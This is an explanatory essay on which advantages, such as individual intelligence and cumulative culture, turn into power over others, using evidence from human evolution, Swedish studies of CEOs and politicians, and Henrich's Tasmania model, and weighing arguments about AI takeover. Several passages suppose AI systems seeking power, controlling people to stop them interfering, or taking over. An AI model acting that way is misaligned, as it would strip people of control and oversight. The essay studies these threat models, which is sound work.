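# Which advantages bring power over others: evidence from evolution, war and business, and what it means for AI

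## What power over others is, and how an advantage turns into it

Power over others is the ability to get people, animals, organisations or machines to do something, or to refrain from doing it, against their own wishes. Historians and political scientists have long argued about which traits bring this power. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because companies are building AI systems that match or exceed people at many kinds of mental work. Any forecast of what these systems could do to people depends on some view of how humans came to rule one another and most other species.

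Physicists do not run governments. They held two of the 541 seats in the United States Congress that convened in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), whereas 31 per cent of representatives and 47 per cent of senators had practised law, and large majorities in both chambers had held elected office before. Physicists are also rare in the general population, so two may be more than their share, and the count does not measure how much a talent for physics helps or hinders a politician. Yet a species that can do physics runs the planet, and many people who worry about AI infer from this that smarter machines would run humans. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that inference because, as he writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), "The physicists are not running the world."

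The two facts are compatible because one concerns people within a society and the other concerns a whole species. Defining a few words precisely will help show how.

### Power, and power over others

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "power" for whatever helps many different agents pursue many different goals in a given environment. Examples include money, weapons, positions of authority, allies and computing hardware. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adopts this definition but points out that having power in this sense implies little about anyone else. For example, a researcher who grows rich by curing cancer gains power without anyone losing it, and the patients become healthy.

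Bales starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power over others, in which one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do something they would not otherwise do. This definition is slightly too broad for a study of domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and assigns positions with the team's agreement and for its good. The players do things they would not have done alone, but it would be odd to call them disempowered. A definition that requires getting people to act "against their own wishes" excludes the coach as long as the players agree.

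The distinction matters because a common argument overlooks it. The argument is that AI systems will seek power, so humans will lose it. Bales shows that this conclusion needs a further step, and there are two obvious candidates. A machine might want to control people in order to use their labour, or to stop them from interfering. Both motives depend on the machine being strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need or fear them. A machine too strong to need or fear people would have little reason to give them orders. It might still ruin them by taking the land and energy they live on, so power over others is only one of several routes to harm.

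Agents often can't be ranked by power in general, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy open to the agent gives every outcome some probability, and such a set of probabilities is called a lottery. Position A confers more power than position B if the agent can reach every lottery from A that it can reach from B, and at least one more. An agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose A than B, since the best lottery in B is also available from A, and for some goals A offers a better one. If A widens the options in every direction, as more money or energy roughly does, an agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose it.

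Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. A general without a treasury and a merchant without an army can each bring about things that the other cannot, so neither one's set of lotteries contains the other's, and the definition cannot rank the two. Tarsney also tries looser definitions, but proves that no definition can both rank every pair of options and describe something that agents with most goals would have reason to pursue. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In other cases, it is usually better to ask who can make whom do what than to ask who is more powerful.

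The AI researcher John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion in *Three Notions of "Power"*, using three people's lives to distinguish three kinds of power. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance, meaning that others backed down. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, but he got poor bargains, since the gifts he sent home with them were often worth more than those they brought. Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which Facebook bought for $1 billion in 2012, when the company had 13 employees. The sale gave him a great deal of bargaining power, the ability to get things in trade, though he had hardly anyone to command. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox, some twenty years before Edward Jenner made the technique popular. Jesty had the third kind of power, the ability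 to get what he wanted, in this one matter because he knew how. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that same year, despite his great authority and wealth.

Only dominance is power over others in the plain sense. Money also gets people to do things, but usually with their agreement, and Jesty's knowledge gave him no power over his neighbours. One form can be used to get another, as a critic of Wentworth points out in the replies. A robber uses threats to get money, and someone with money can buy guns to threaten people. Wentworth sees dominance as a crude way of avoiding fights, which scales badly because everything has to go through the person at the top, and guesses that it will matter less among very capable agents. The critic disagrees, and thinks that credible threats hold up law, taxation and defence and will continue to do so however clever everyone becomes. Both rely mostly on intuition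 and analogy, and the dispute remains open.

### Advantages, and how they convert

An advantage is a trait in which one agent or group exceeds its rivals. The trait must be measured separately from the power it is supposed to explain. Patel learned this after defining intelligence, in conversation, as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, the most intelligent people alive must be the leaders of the great powers, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent person in history. If intelligence is defined that way, it brings power by definition, and no evidence from war or business could count against the claim that it does. Test scores, troop numbers and speed of work can be measured separately from power, so evidence can show that they made no difference.

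Conversion is the process by which an advantage becomes power over others. It usually takes several steps. A skill yields a product, the product brings in money, weapons or allies, and these make other people comply. Any of these steps can fail, but a skill that brings its owner no power may still help make their country powerful. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. But Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had a great many people like him, and Patel counts them among the reasons it could build a global empire.

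In an invented example, two villages of 100 people, East and West, share a river. Each villager harvests 10 sacks of grain a year, just enough to live on. Some villagers are good at digging canals, and each digger adds 0.2 sacks to the harvest of everyone in the same village. East has 30 diggers and West has 3, so an East villager harvests 10 + (30 × 0.2) = 16 sacks and a West villager 10 + (3 × 0.2) = 10.6. A digger in East has no more grain than a neighbour who cannot dig, and no more say in village affairs. But the diggers give East a much larger surplus than West. At 10 sacks a guard, East can feed 60 guards from its surplus and West can feed 6. If the people of East agree to pool their grain, they can decide who gets the water.

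Now suppose one person in West has a gift for intrigue and can get half a sack from each of the other 99. The intriguer collects 49.5 sacks, hires four guards and becomes chief. No amount of digging would have achieved this, because everybody shares the grain that digging adds, which makes the whole village richer but leaves the ranks inside it unchanged. Against East, the gift for intrigue is useless, because it only moves grain from one villager to another. West still harvests 1,060 sacks, and thirty intriguers would only compete for the same 60 spare ones.

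Skill at physics looks more like skill at digging than skill at intrigue. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones for a comparable pattern in real data, in which a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. The national correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because rich countries also have the schools and nutrition that raise test scores. Even so, a trait's value to a group can't be inferred from its value to a member, or the other way round. With AI, it is also uncertain what counts as a member and what counts as a group, because thousands of copies of one system might behave as a single agent, a firm or a crowd.

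### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the advantages that bring power over others from those that merely keep company with it.

1. Did the advantage decide the outcome when the two sides were otherwise alike? An army with better rifles may also have had more food and a weaker enemy. The most telling contests are those between sides that matched in other respects, or those in which the side with the advantage was behind on everything else and still won.

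2. Does it work without the consent of those it dominates? A president's orders carry weight because, as Patel notes, hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and people can withdraw that regard. Trade needs agreement too. Force does not, though it has costs of its own: Bales expects that people would retaliate against a machine that attacked them, with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled, so that a machine might find it cheaper to trade.

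3. What else must be in place? The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between what an AI system can do and what it changes in the world. Developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the evident cost. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, on this view, and a better design will not remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, hold on the contrary that even small intellectual advantages can become large practical ones and compound quickly. Which account fits depends on the advantage and on the factories, allies or legal standing that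 it needs before it pays.

4. Does the lead last? Rivals imitate, buy the same equipment or combine against the leader. Conversion takes time as well, so what counts is whether the lead outlives the conversion. A ten-year lead is worth little if it takes twenty years to turn it into an army, and a lead of some months could be enough where conversion takes days.

### What the historical evidence can show

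Human evolution, military history and competition between firms all bear on these questions, and each has a different weakness as evidence. Evolution offers only one case of a species gaining control over most others. In that case large brains, language, tools, inherited knowledge and cooperation among strangers developed together, so we can't compare it with a case in which one of them was missing. Carlsmith, who takes the danger from AI seriously, acknowledges that a lone, uneducated human would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He leaves open how much of human dominance comes from intelligence and how much from culture, technology and economic exchange. Experiments on living people and apes can separate some of these traits, but they measure skill at a task, and it takes several more steps to turn that skill into power over others.

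There are far more wars and firms, and researchers can compare them statistically. But these cases are not fully independent, so a thousand battles may provide only a few dozen separate tests of an idea. Armies copy one another's weapons and drill, the same few states fight in war after war, and firms in one industry share its laws, suppliers and slumps.

Selection effects, the distortions that arise when only some cases get recorded or chosen, affect all three kinds of evidence. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are much better known than the expeditions that failed. Business writers study companies that survived. The argument from human dominance has the same flaw, because it starts from the one species that became dominant. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Studying winners mostly makes the traits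 they share look more powerful than they are. Failures are therefore valuable evidence, since one well-documented case of a side that had an advantage, used it and lost is enough to show that the advantage is not sufficient by itself.

A neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs through about two billion cycles, a ratio that Carlsmith, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts at roughly ten million. A cycle is not a thought, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much faster a machine thinks. But if machines thought even ten thousand times faster than people, no army or firm in history would have held a comparable lead in speed, and predicting the effects of the machines' lead from past ones would mean extrapolating well beyond the data. Human abilities also change, since they depend on people's tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those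 tools. History is a better guide to the obstacles to turning an ability into rule over others than to how large a machine's abilities might become. It is a poor guide to how much influence humans can have over AI, because they decide much about how AI systems are built and what they are given to control, whereas chimpanzees had no hand in the evolution of humans.

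## Individual intelligence

Humans decide where tigers may live, and tigers have no say in where humans live. A common explanation is that people are cleverer than tigers, and the best-known argument for fearing advanced AI starts from there. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans dominate other animals because each human is smarter than any other animal.
2. What gave humans this power would give it to machines as well.
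3. Machines will be smarter than humans.
4. Machines will therefore dominate humans.

The research group AI Impacts gives a broader version in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which attributes human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities" together. Including coordination matters because someone can accept that humans dominate through their brains and still doubt that individual intelligence explains it.

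Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an early version of the argument in 2007. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he describes life on Earth five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species had a weapon that gave it a lasting advantage. An observer would have had no reason to expect the soft, weak-fingered ancestors of humans to produce steel, let alone nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky credits all of it to the brain. He uses this history to answer people who ask where an AI would get money, or who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, since humans invented both money and guns. He says little about how long this took or how many people took part.

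Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power". AI Frontiers (2025) summarises the book as arguing that people would lose control of a superhuman AI by default. In an online supplement, *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nerds do not run the world. But they use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's charm as well as an engineer's skill, because both come from the brain.

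Such a broad meaning brings back Patel's problem, because it comes close to making intelligence bring power by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* by splitting intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is easy to measure separately from power. For example, a forecaster can earn a score based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what then happened. Steering means bringing about a chosen result. We can measure it in a narrow setting such as chess, where the program Stockfish steers better than any human and has power over nobody. In politics, though, it is hard to distinguish skill at steering a country from power over it.

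### The wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who later led AI research at Meta, thinks the argument confuses intelligence with dominance. Even among humans, he wrote on Twitter, "it's not the smartest among us who dominate the others", and the smartest are often not the ones who want to. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in hierarchies and have a drive to dominate, while orangutans are clever but not social, and LeCun says they lack that drive. He expects engineers to build AI systems that resemble a brilliant employee who doesn't want the boss's job.

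Yudkowsky and Soares agree with LeCun that intelligence does not determine what someone wants. Two excellent generals may fight on opposite sides, even though two excellent forecasters will tend to make the same predictions. But Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from LeCun's, that making a system more capable will not make its goals good, so his loyal assistant will exist only if engineers learn to set goals reliably. A machine could also seek power without any drive to dominate, because money and allies are useful for many other goals.

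How strong an AI's motive to take over would be depends on how difficult a takeover is. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that taking over the universe would help with almost any human goal, including finding romance, but is far too difficult for anyone to consider. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) treats it as an open, numerical question whether a takeover would be so much easier for an AI that it became the sensible choice ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

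LeCun's observation about people may also reflect differences in how much they want power. If many of the cleverest people would rather do something else, their absence from high office is weak evidence about how much power they could gain if they tried.

### How much one mind adds

Grace's main objection is to the claim that humans owe their position to individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's comforts took a great deal of intelligence, almost all of it other people's. They made the discoveries, passed them on, and built the banks and communications through which strangers work together. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence alone would give a machine almost nothing.

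The same goes for large projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for thinking quickly. Grace estimates that anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

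That factor assumes that the intelligence of individuals adds up when they work together, which Soares doubts. Grace had made the related point that corporations also pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, yet have not taken over the world. Soares replied on Twitter that humans can't "stack into superintelligent corps". In his view, a corporation has many workers and a lot of knowledge but does not think like a mind far above the human level, so its record is poor evidence about what such a mind would do.

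Which of them is right depends on the work. Much of the Manhattan Project was building and running plants to make bomb-grade uranium and plutonium, and more workers get more of that done. Grace acknowledges that hard proofs are different, and gives an example in which several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Society as a whole can't solve it either, so the first machine to do so overtakes the best mathematician and the rest of humanity at the same moment. One superior mind can therefore matter a great deal where success depends on a single insight, but wars and election campaigns mostly need many people doing many different things.

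Grace does not conclude that AI is harmless. AI systems can read most of what people have written, and Grace guesses that they will be better than people at using it and at coordinating. But what anyone gets out of a society depends on their place in it, including whether others employ them, pay them or listen to them. Customers usually get the work an AI system does and its owner gets the payment, so the system could do excellent work for years without acquiring anything of its own.

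Patel goes further and argues that power comes mostly from that social position, meaning the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. He thinks games such as Go and *Diplomacy* give a misleading picture of power because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. Developers mostly train AI systems to do economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that progress at these tasks brings much power. He grants that a machine could also have a politician's skills and drives.

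Yudkowsky and Soares would count those skills as intelligence, so this disagreement is partly about what the word "intelligence" means. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* makes a similar point about YouTube stars, who may look less intellectual than their critics but are in a mental struggle against one another and the site's algorithm. The remaining disagreement is over whether a system that gets better at code and proofs also gets better at winning people over, or whether developers would have to train that skill separately.

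### Is the human range narrow?

A common reply to LeCun is that humans are too alike in intelligence for comparisons between them to reveal much. The gap between a dull human and a brilliant one might be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a human. If so, watching who wins elections would not reveal how much power the larger gap brings.

Grace answers with evidence from chess. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, about 2,000 points separate the best human players from the worst, while amateurs are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. With a 2,000-point gap, the weaker player can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997, so they took about forty years to cross the human range.

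The comparison relies partly on guesses from a web forum, which Grace used for the rating of random play. Much of the gap between chess players also comes from years of study, so it is weak evidence of how much their brains differed to begin with. Still, the comparison shows that people vary widely in at least one demanding mental skill. Nobody has a scale of general intelligence that runs from mice through people to machines, so the claim that humans differ only slightly is hard to confirm or refute.

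### Swedish bosses and politicians

Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of the population, earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. But income is a poor measure of power over others. Better evidence comes from Sweden, which for decades made nearly all young men take two days of tests for military service, usually at the age of 18. Economists have linked the results to the men's later careers. Because the tests came first, a powerful job could not have raised anyone's score.

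*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) covers 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom were chief executive officer (CEO) of a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. It examines three traits: cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. The military's cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists interviewed the men to grade their noncognitive ability, giving high marks for independence, persistence, emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. The study defines a large company as one with assets of at least 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion.

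| Trait at age 18 | Share of men below the median large-company CEO | Weight in predicting who becomes a CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | |

Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate less with abstract intelligence than with height. Among Swedish CEOs, however, intelligence mattered more than height, though only about half as much as the qualities that psychologists graded.

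Intelligence was still far from decisive. The figures that Adams and colleagues report imply that there were only about 145 large-company CEOs in the sample. If companies had chosen them purely by cognitive score, all of them would have come from roughly the top 0.01 per cent of men. In fact the median one was in the top 17 per cent, and fewer than one in five were in the top 5 per cent. Large-company CEOs earned about 12 times as much as men outside the high-skill professions in the study, and still 9.7 times as much once the economists had adjusted for all three traits. Birth and ownership offered another way in. CEOs of family firms who were founders or heirs scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than CEOs of other companies. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and equals 15 points on an IQ test.)

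Some of the cleverest men may not have wanted the job, but that can't be the whole explanation. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues have considered this possibility, since many talented people may feel that the pay does not make up for the pressure and uncertainty. But about 18,000 men who had gone into management had a better combination of traits than the median large-company CEO, more than a hundred for every man who reached the top. It is unlikely that nearly all of them had no wish to climb further.

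Politics shows a similar pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, combined the military scores with records of everyone who stood for a Swedish municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, over 200,000 people. Average scores rose at each step from losing candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. On the cognitive test, mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 IQ points. Doctors scored higher still. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but the academics had some of the lowest marks for leadership, which military psychologists assessed by interview.

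Family privilege might explain both high scores and a political career, so Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with their siblings. The gap in cognitive scores between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so most of the difference was within families. Siblings are the closest match in these data to rivals who are otherwise alike, but they may differ in ambition, which the military did not test directly.

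Even so, scores and influence did not always rise together. Members of parliament scored higher than mayors, but Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, because municipalities run schools, care for the elderly and spend about a quarter of the country's gross domestic product.

Both studies cover men in a peaceful democracy, where voters, parties and company boards fill the top jobs. They show who gets chosen for authority, but they can't show whether intelligence helps someone rule people who would never have chosen them.

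### What a weak correlation implies

LeCun's observation is just what one would expect if intelligence helped people to gain power but many other things did too. Suppose that the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that one trait rises in exact step with the other. Suppose also that both follow a bell curve. A person's expected power, in standard deviations above the average, is then the correlation multiplied by their intelligence:

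0.3 × 4 = 1.2

About one person in 30,000 is 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Such a person can expect to be only 1.2 standard deviations above average in power, which is more power than about 88 per cent of people have.

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but it roughly fits the Swedish CEOs. If men are ranked by the size of the company they run, the top 145 are about 4 standard deviations above the mean. Their average score on the cognitive test was roughly 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.3 times as far.

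A correlation this weak can still greatly change a person's odds of gaining power. Someone 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence has about a 1 in 600 chance of being at least that far above average in power, some fifty times the chance of a person picked at random. But few people are that intelligent. A country of ten million would have about 320 people at least 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 320 that far above average in power, and on average fewer than one person would be in both groups. The smartest people would almost never be among the most powerful, even though intelligence had helped them more than most traits could.

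The calculation compares people who differ in intelligence but have nearly everything else in common, including language, hands, a human lifespan and a recognised place in society, so none of this settles what happens between species, or between people and machines. A mouse lacks most of these things, so we can't use differences between people to work out how much of the human lead over mice comes from intelligence. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously come to dominate them, so comparisons between other species don't provide a simple rule either.

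IQ also has no clear meaning for a machine more intelligent than every human, because it ranks people against one another. Extending the line to such a machine would be guesswork. It might steepen if a mind far enough ahead found routes to power that no human has thought of, or flatten if power depended on a degree of trust that people refused to give a machine. An AI system could start with a large lead in intelligence but very little money, standing or support, and Grace knows of no good reason to assume that its intelligence would eventually outweigh those disadvantages.

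### Room above the human level

A machine can far surpass people only at tasks where human performance leaves much room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and a superhuman designer could do little to improve the fork. Grace expects more room in contests, where being better than the opponent always helps, and in work limited by how fast someone can think. There should also be plenty of room in tasks for which people use mental abilities suited to some other purpose. For example, Grace suspects that people do mathematics partly with their capacity for imagining physical objects.

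Results from the autumn of 2026 showed that mathematics does have room. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky had included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in a list of promises that would sound absurd coming from a single source. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. That month OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two very large matrices with n rows each takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that uses a counterexample to answer the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional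 spaces. The website Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

These problems had difficulty 10 in Grace's sense. The whole profession had worked on them and failed, so by solving them AI surpassed both the best individual mathematicians and all mathematicians together.

The proofs by themselves gave the AI systems no power over anyone, since they forced nobody to act against their own wishes. Mathematicians accept a proof, whoever wrote it, when they or a proof-checking program can verify it. Once it is public, anyone can use it, just as everyone in the invented village of East shared the extra grain from the canals. The companies get the prestige and any business that follows from it. Anthropic's researchers confirmed Claude's argument, and Anthropic published it.

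Some mathematical discoveries would be easier to turn into power. A fast way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers would break widely used encryption, and whoever had it first could read other people's messages and perhaps empty their accounts. They would still need access to networks and a way to use what they learned.

Success in mathematics also doesn't guarantee that AI can surpass humans by as much in the skills that make people comply. Small errors in a weather forecast grow quickly, so Grace doubts that AI will predict the weather much further ahead than people do, and plans that depend on the reactions of millions of people may run into the same difficulty. In a contest, both sides often improve equally, as when superb automated prosecutors face superb automated defence lawyers. Humans will also have AI tools, so the gap that matters for control is between an AI system acting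 for itself and people equipped with similar AI.

Soares believes that thinking better than humans do could still add a great deal in the areas that matter for power. In his reply to Grace he cites the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in living cells, as evidence that some extraordinary abilities are out of reach only because nobody has thought well enough. A mind that could design similar machinery might gain weapons or factories that no state possesses. The ribosome proves that physics allows such machines. But besides thought, designing new ones has so far taken laboratories, materials and many failed experiments, and nobody knows to what extent better thinking could replace these.

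## Knowledge that builds up over generations

Working alone, few people could figure out how to make a good bow, and nobody could figure out how to make a jet engine. People learn such skills from others, improve some of them a little and pass them on. After enough generations, the result is beyond what any one person could invent. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. Other apes also pick up habits from one another, but their habits hardly build up.

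In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that cumulative culture did more than raw intellect to make humans powerful. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, summarise his claim that humans can live in so many habitats and dominate most of the animals there because of the technology and institutions that culture produces, rather than because individuals are smart. Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob relies on the same idea. If Henrich is right, a machine's power would depend heavily on how much human knowledge it could absorb and how fast it could add more.

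### Explorers and cassava

Part of Henrich's evidence is that stranded European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years, as he tells Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the foragers and more advanced equipment, but they did not know how to find and prepare the local food. In one Australian case, the explorers' camels escaped and did better than their owners. Camels can smell water a mile away and detoxify plants in their guts, and feral camels still live in central Australia. Henrich says human bodies are worse at detoxifying food than even chimpanzees' bodies, because people now use cultural practices to detoxify it.

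Bitter cassava, a root crop from South America, contains cyanide. Rinsing improves the taste, so the food seems safe, but people who only rinse it accumulate the poison over the years. South Americans developed a long procedure that prevents this, without needing to know any chemistry. Henrich argues that families who processed their cassava more thoroughly were healthier and had more children, and that neighbours copied many of the habits of successful families, including their recipes. The plant later reached Africa without the procedure, and people there who ate badly processed cassava suffered from cyanide poisoning and goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland.

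Comparing the explorers with the foragers comes close to isolating the effect of knowledge, because the two groups hardly differed in intelligence. The comparison is imperfect because expeditions that starved are more famous than those that coped, and because a small, exhausted party has little time to learn. It also concerns survival rather than power over others. The foragers' knowledge kept them alive for millennia, but it did not stop the explorers' countrymen from taking their land.

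Culture also depends on brains that can absorb it. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and when there is little worth copying, an animal does better to use that energy to solve problems alone. Henrich thinks several conditions helped human ancestors get past this obstacle two or three million years ago. The climate was changing slowly enough for parents' knowledge to stay useful but too fast for instinct to keep up. Our ancestors also had free hands, and they probably lived in large groups for protection from predators, which made it more likely that somebody nearby was doing something worth copying. On this account, the unusual mental ability that gave humans their position is mainly the ability to learn from one another.

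### Toddlers and apes

If that is correct, small children should be better than apes at learning from others before they are better at much else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward after someone moved it, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had just watched, follow a person's gaze or work out what someone was trying to do.

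| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, whereas a general advantage in intelligence should have put them ahead on both the physical and the social ones. Much of their social lead comes from one skill, learning by demonstration. Without it, the gap in the social average shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Each participant had only three trials at that skill, but cumulative culture depends on it more than on any other.

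Humans designed and ran the tests, so the children were watching their own species and the apes were not. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with a human or another ape. But the children also beat the apes on three tasks about physical causes, such as inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore take more seriously the objection that humans might be set apart by a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Testing two-year-olds also cannot show how much of an adult's reasoning comes from culture and how much from further brain growth.

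### A model of gain and loss

A talent for learning from others doesn't guarantee that knowledge will build up, because most copies are worse than the original. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model to find out when improvement outpaces loss. It works as follows:

1. A population contains N learners, who differ in some skill, such as making fishing nets.
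2. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person.
3. Most of them fall short. The most common result lies below that person's level by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to copy.
4. The results also vary, with a spread of β. Through luck or a successful experiment, a few learners end up better than the person they copied.
5. The next generation copies the best of these, and the process repeats.

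Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Two properties of this curve give the result. The best of N people is on average β × ln N above the population's average, where ln is the natural logarithm, so copying the best person instead of an average one gains that much. The average copy differs from the original by −α + βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. Adding the gain and the copying error gives the change in average skill per generation:

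−α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill grows when this is positive, which means when N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). Suppose that α is seven times β. The threshold is then

e^(7 − 0.577) = e^6.423 ≈ 616

The skill improves with more than about 616 learners and decays with fewer. An easier skill with a ratio of 6 needs 227 learners, while a harder one with a ratio of 8 needs 1,674.

In the model, a large population can keep skills that a small one loses, even though no individual becomes cleverer. More variety in people's mistakes (a larger β) helps because it produces more lucky improvements to copy. Adding learners has diminishing returns because each doubling of N adds the same amount, so going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 helps as much as going from a million to two million.

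*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) uses the term "collective brain" for a community whose members learn from one another in this way. It points out that several people often invented the same thing independently, as with calculus and the telephone. The ingredients were already circulating, so such inventions depended less on any one genius than the usual stories suggest.

### Tasmania

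Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared from the site by about 3,500 years ago.

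About 4,000 people lived on Tasmania when Europeans came. Henrich leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives 800 to 1,000 learners for each skill. That is enough to keep a skill with a ratio of 7 but not one with a ratio of 8, which a connected population of 4,000 learners could have kept. The model therefore predicts that isolation would destroy the hardest skills and spare the easier ones. Tasmanian stone tools did improve a little while bone tools disappeared.

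Some archaeologists think instead that Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate but used bows, nets and harpoons. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and the Fuegians kept in touch with peoples to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

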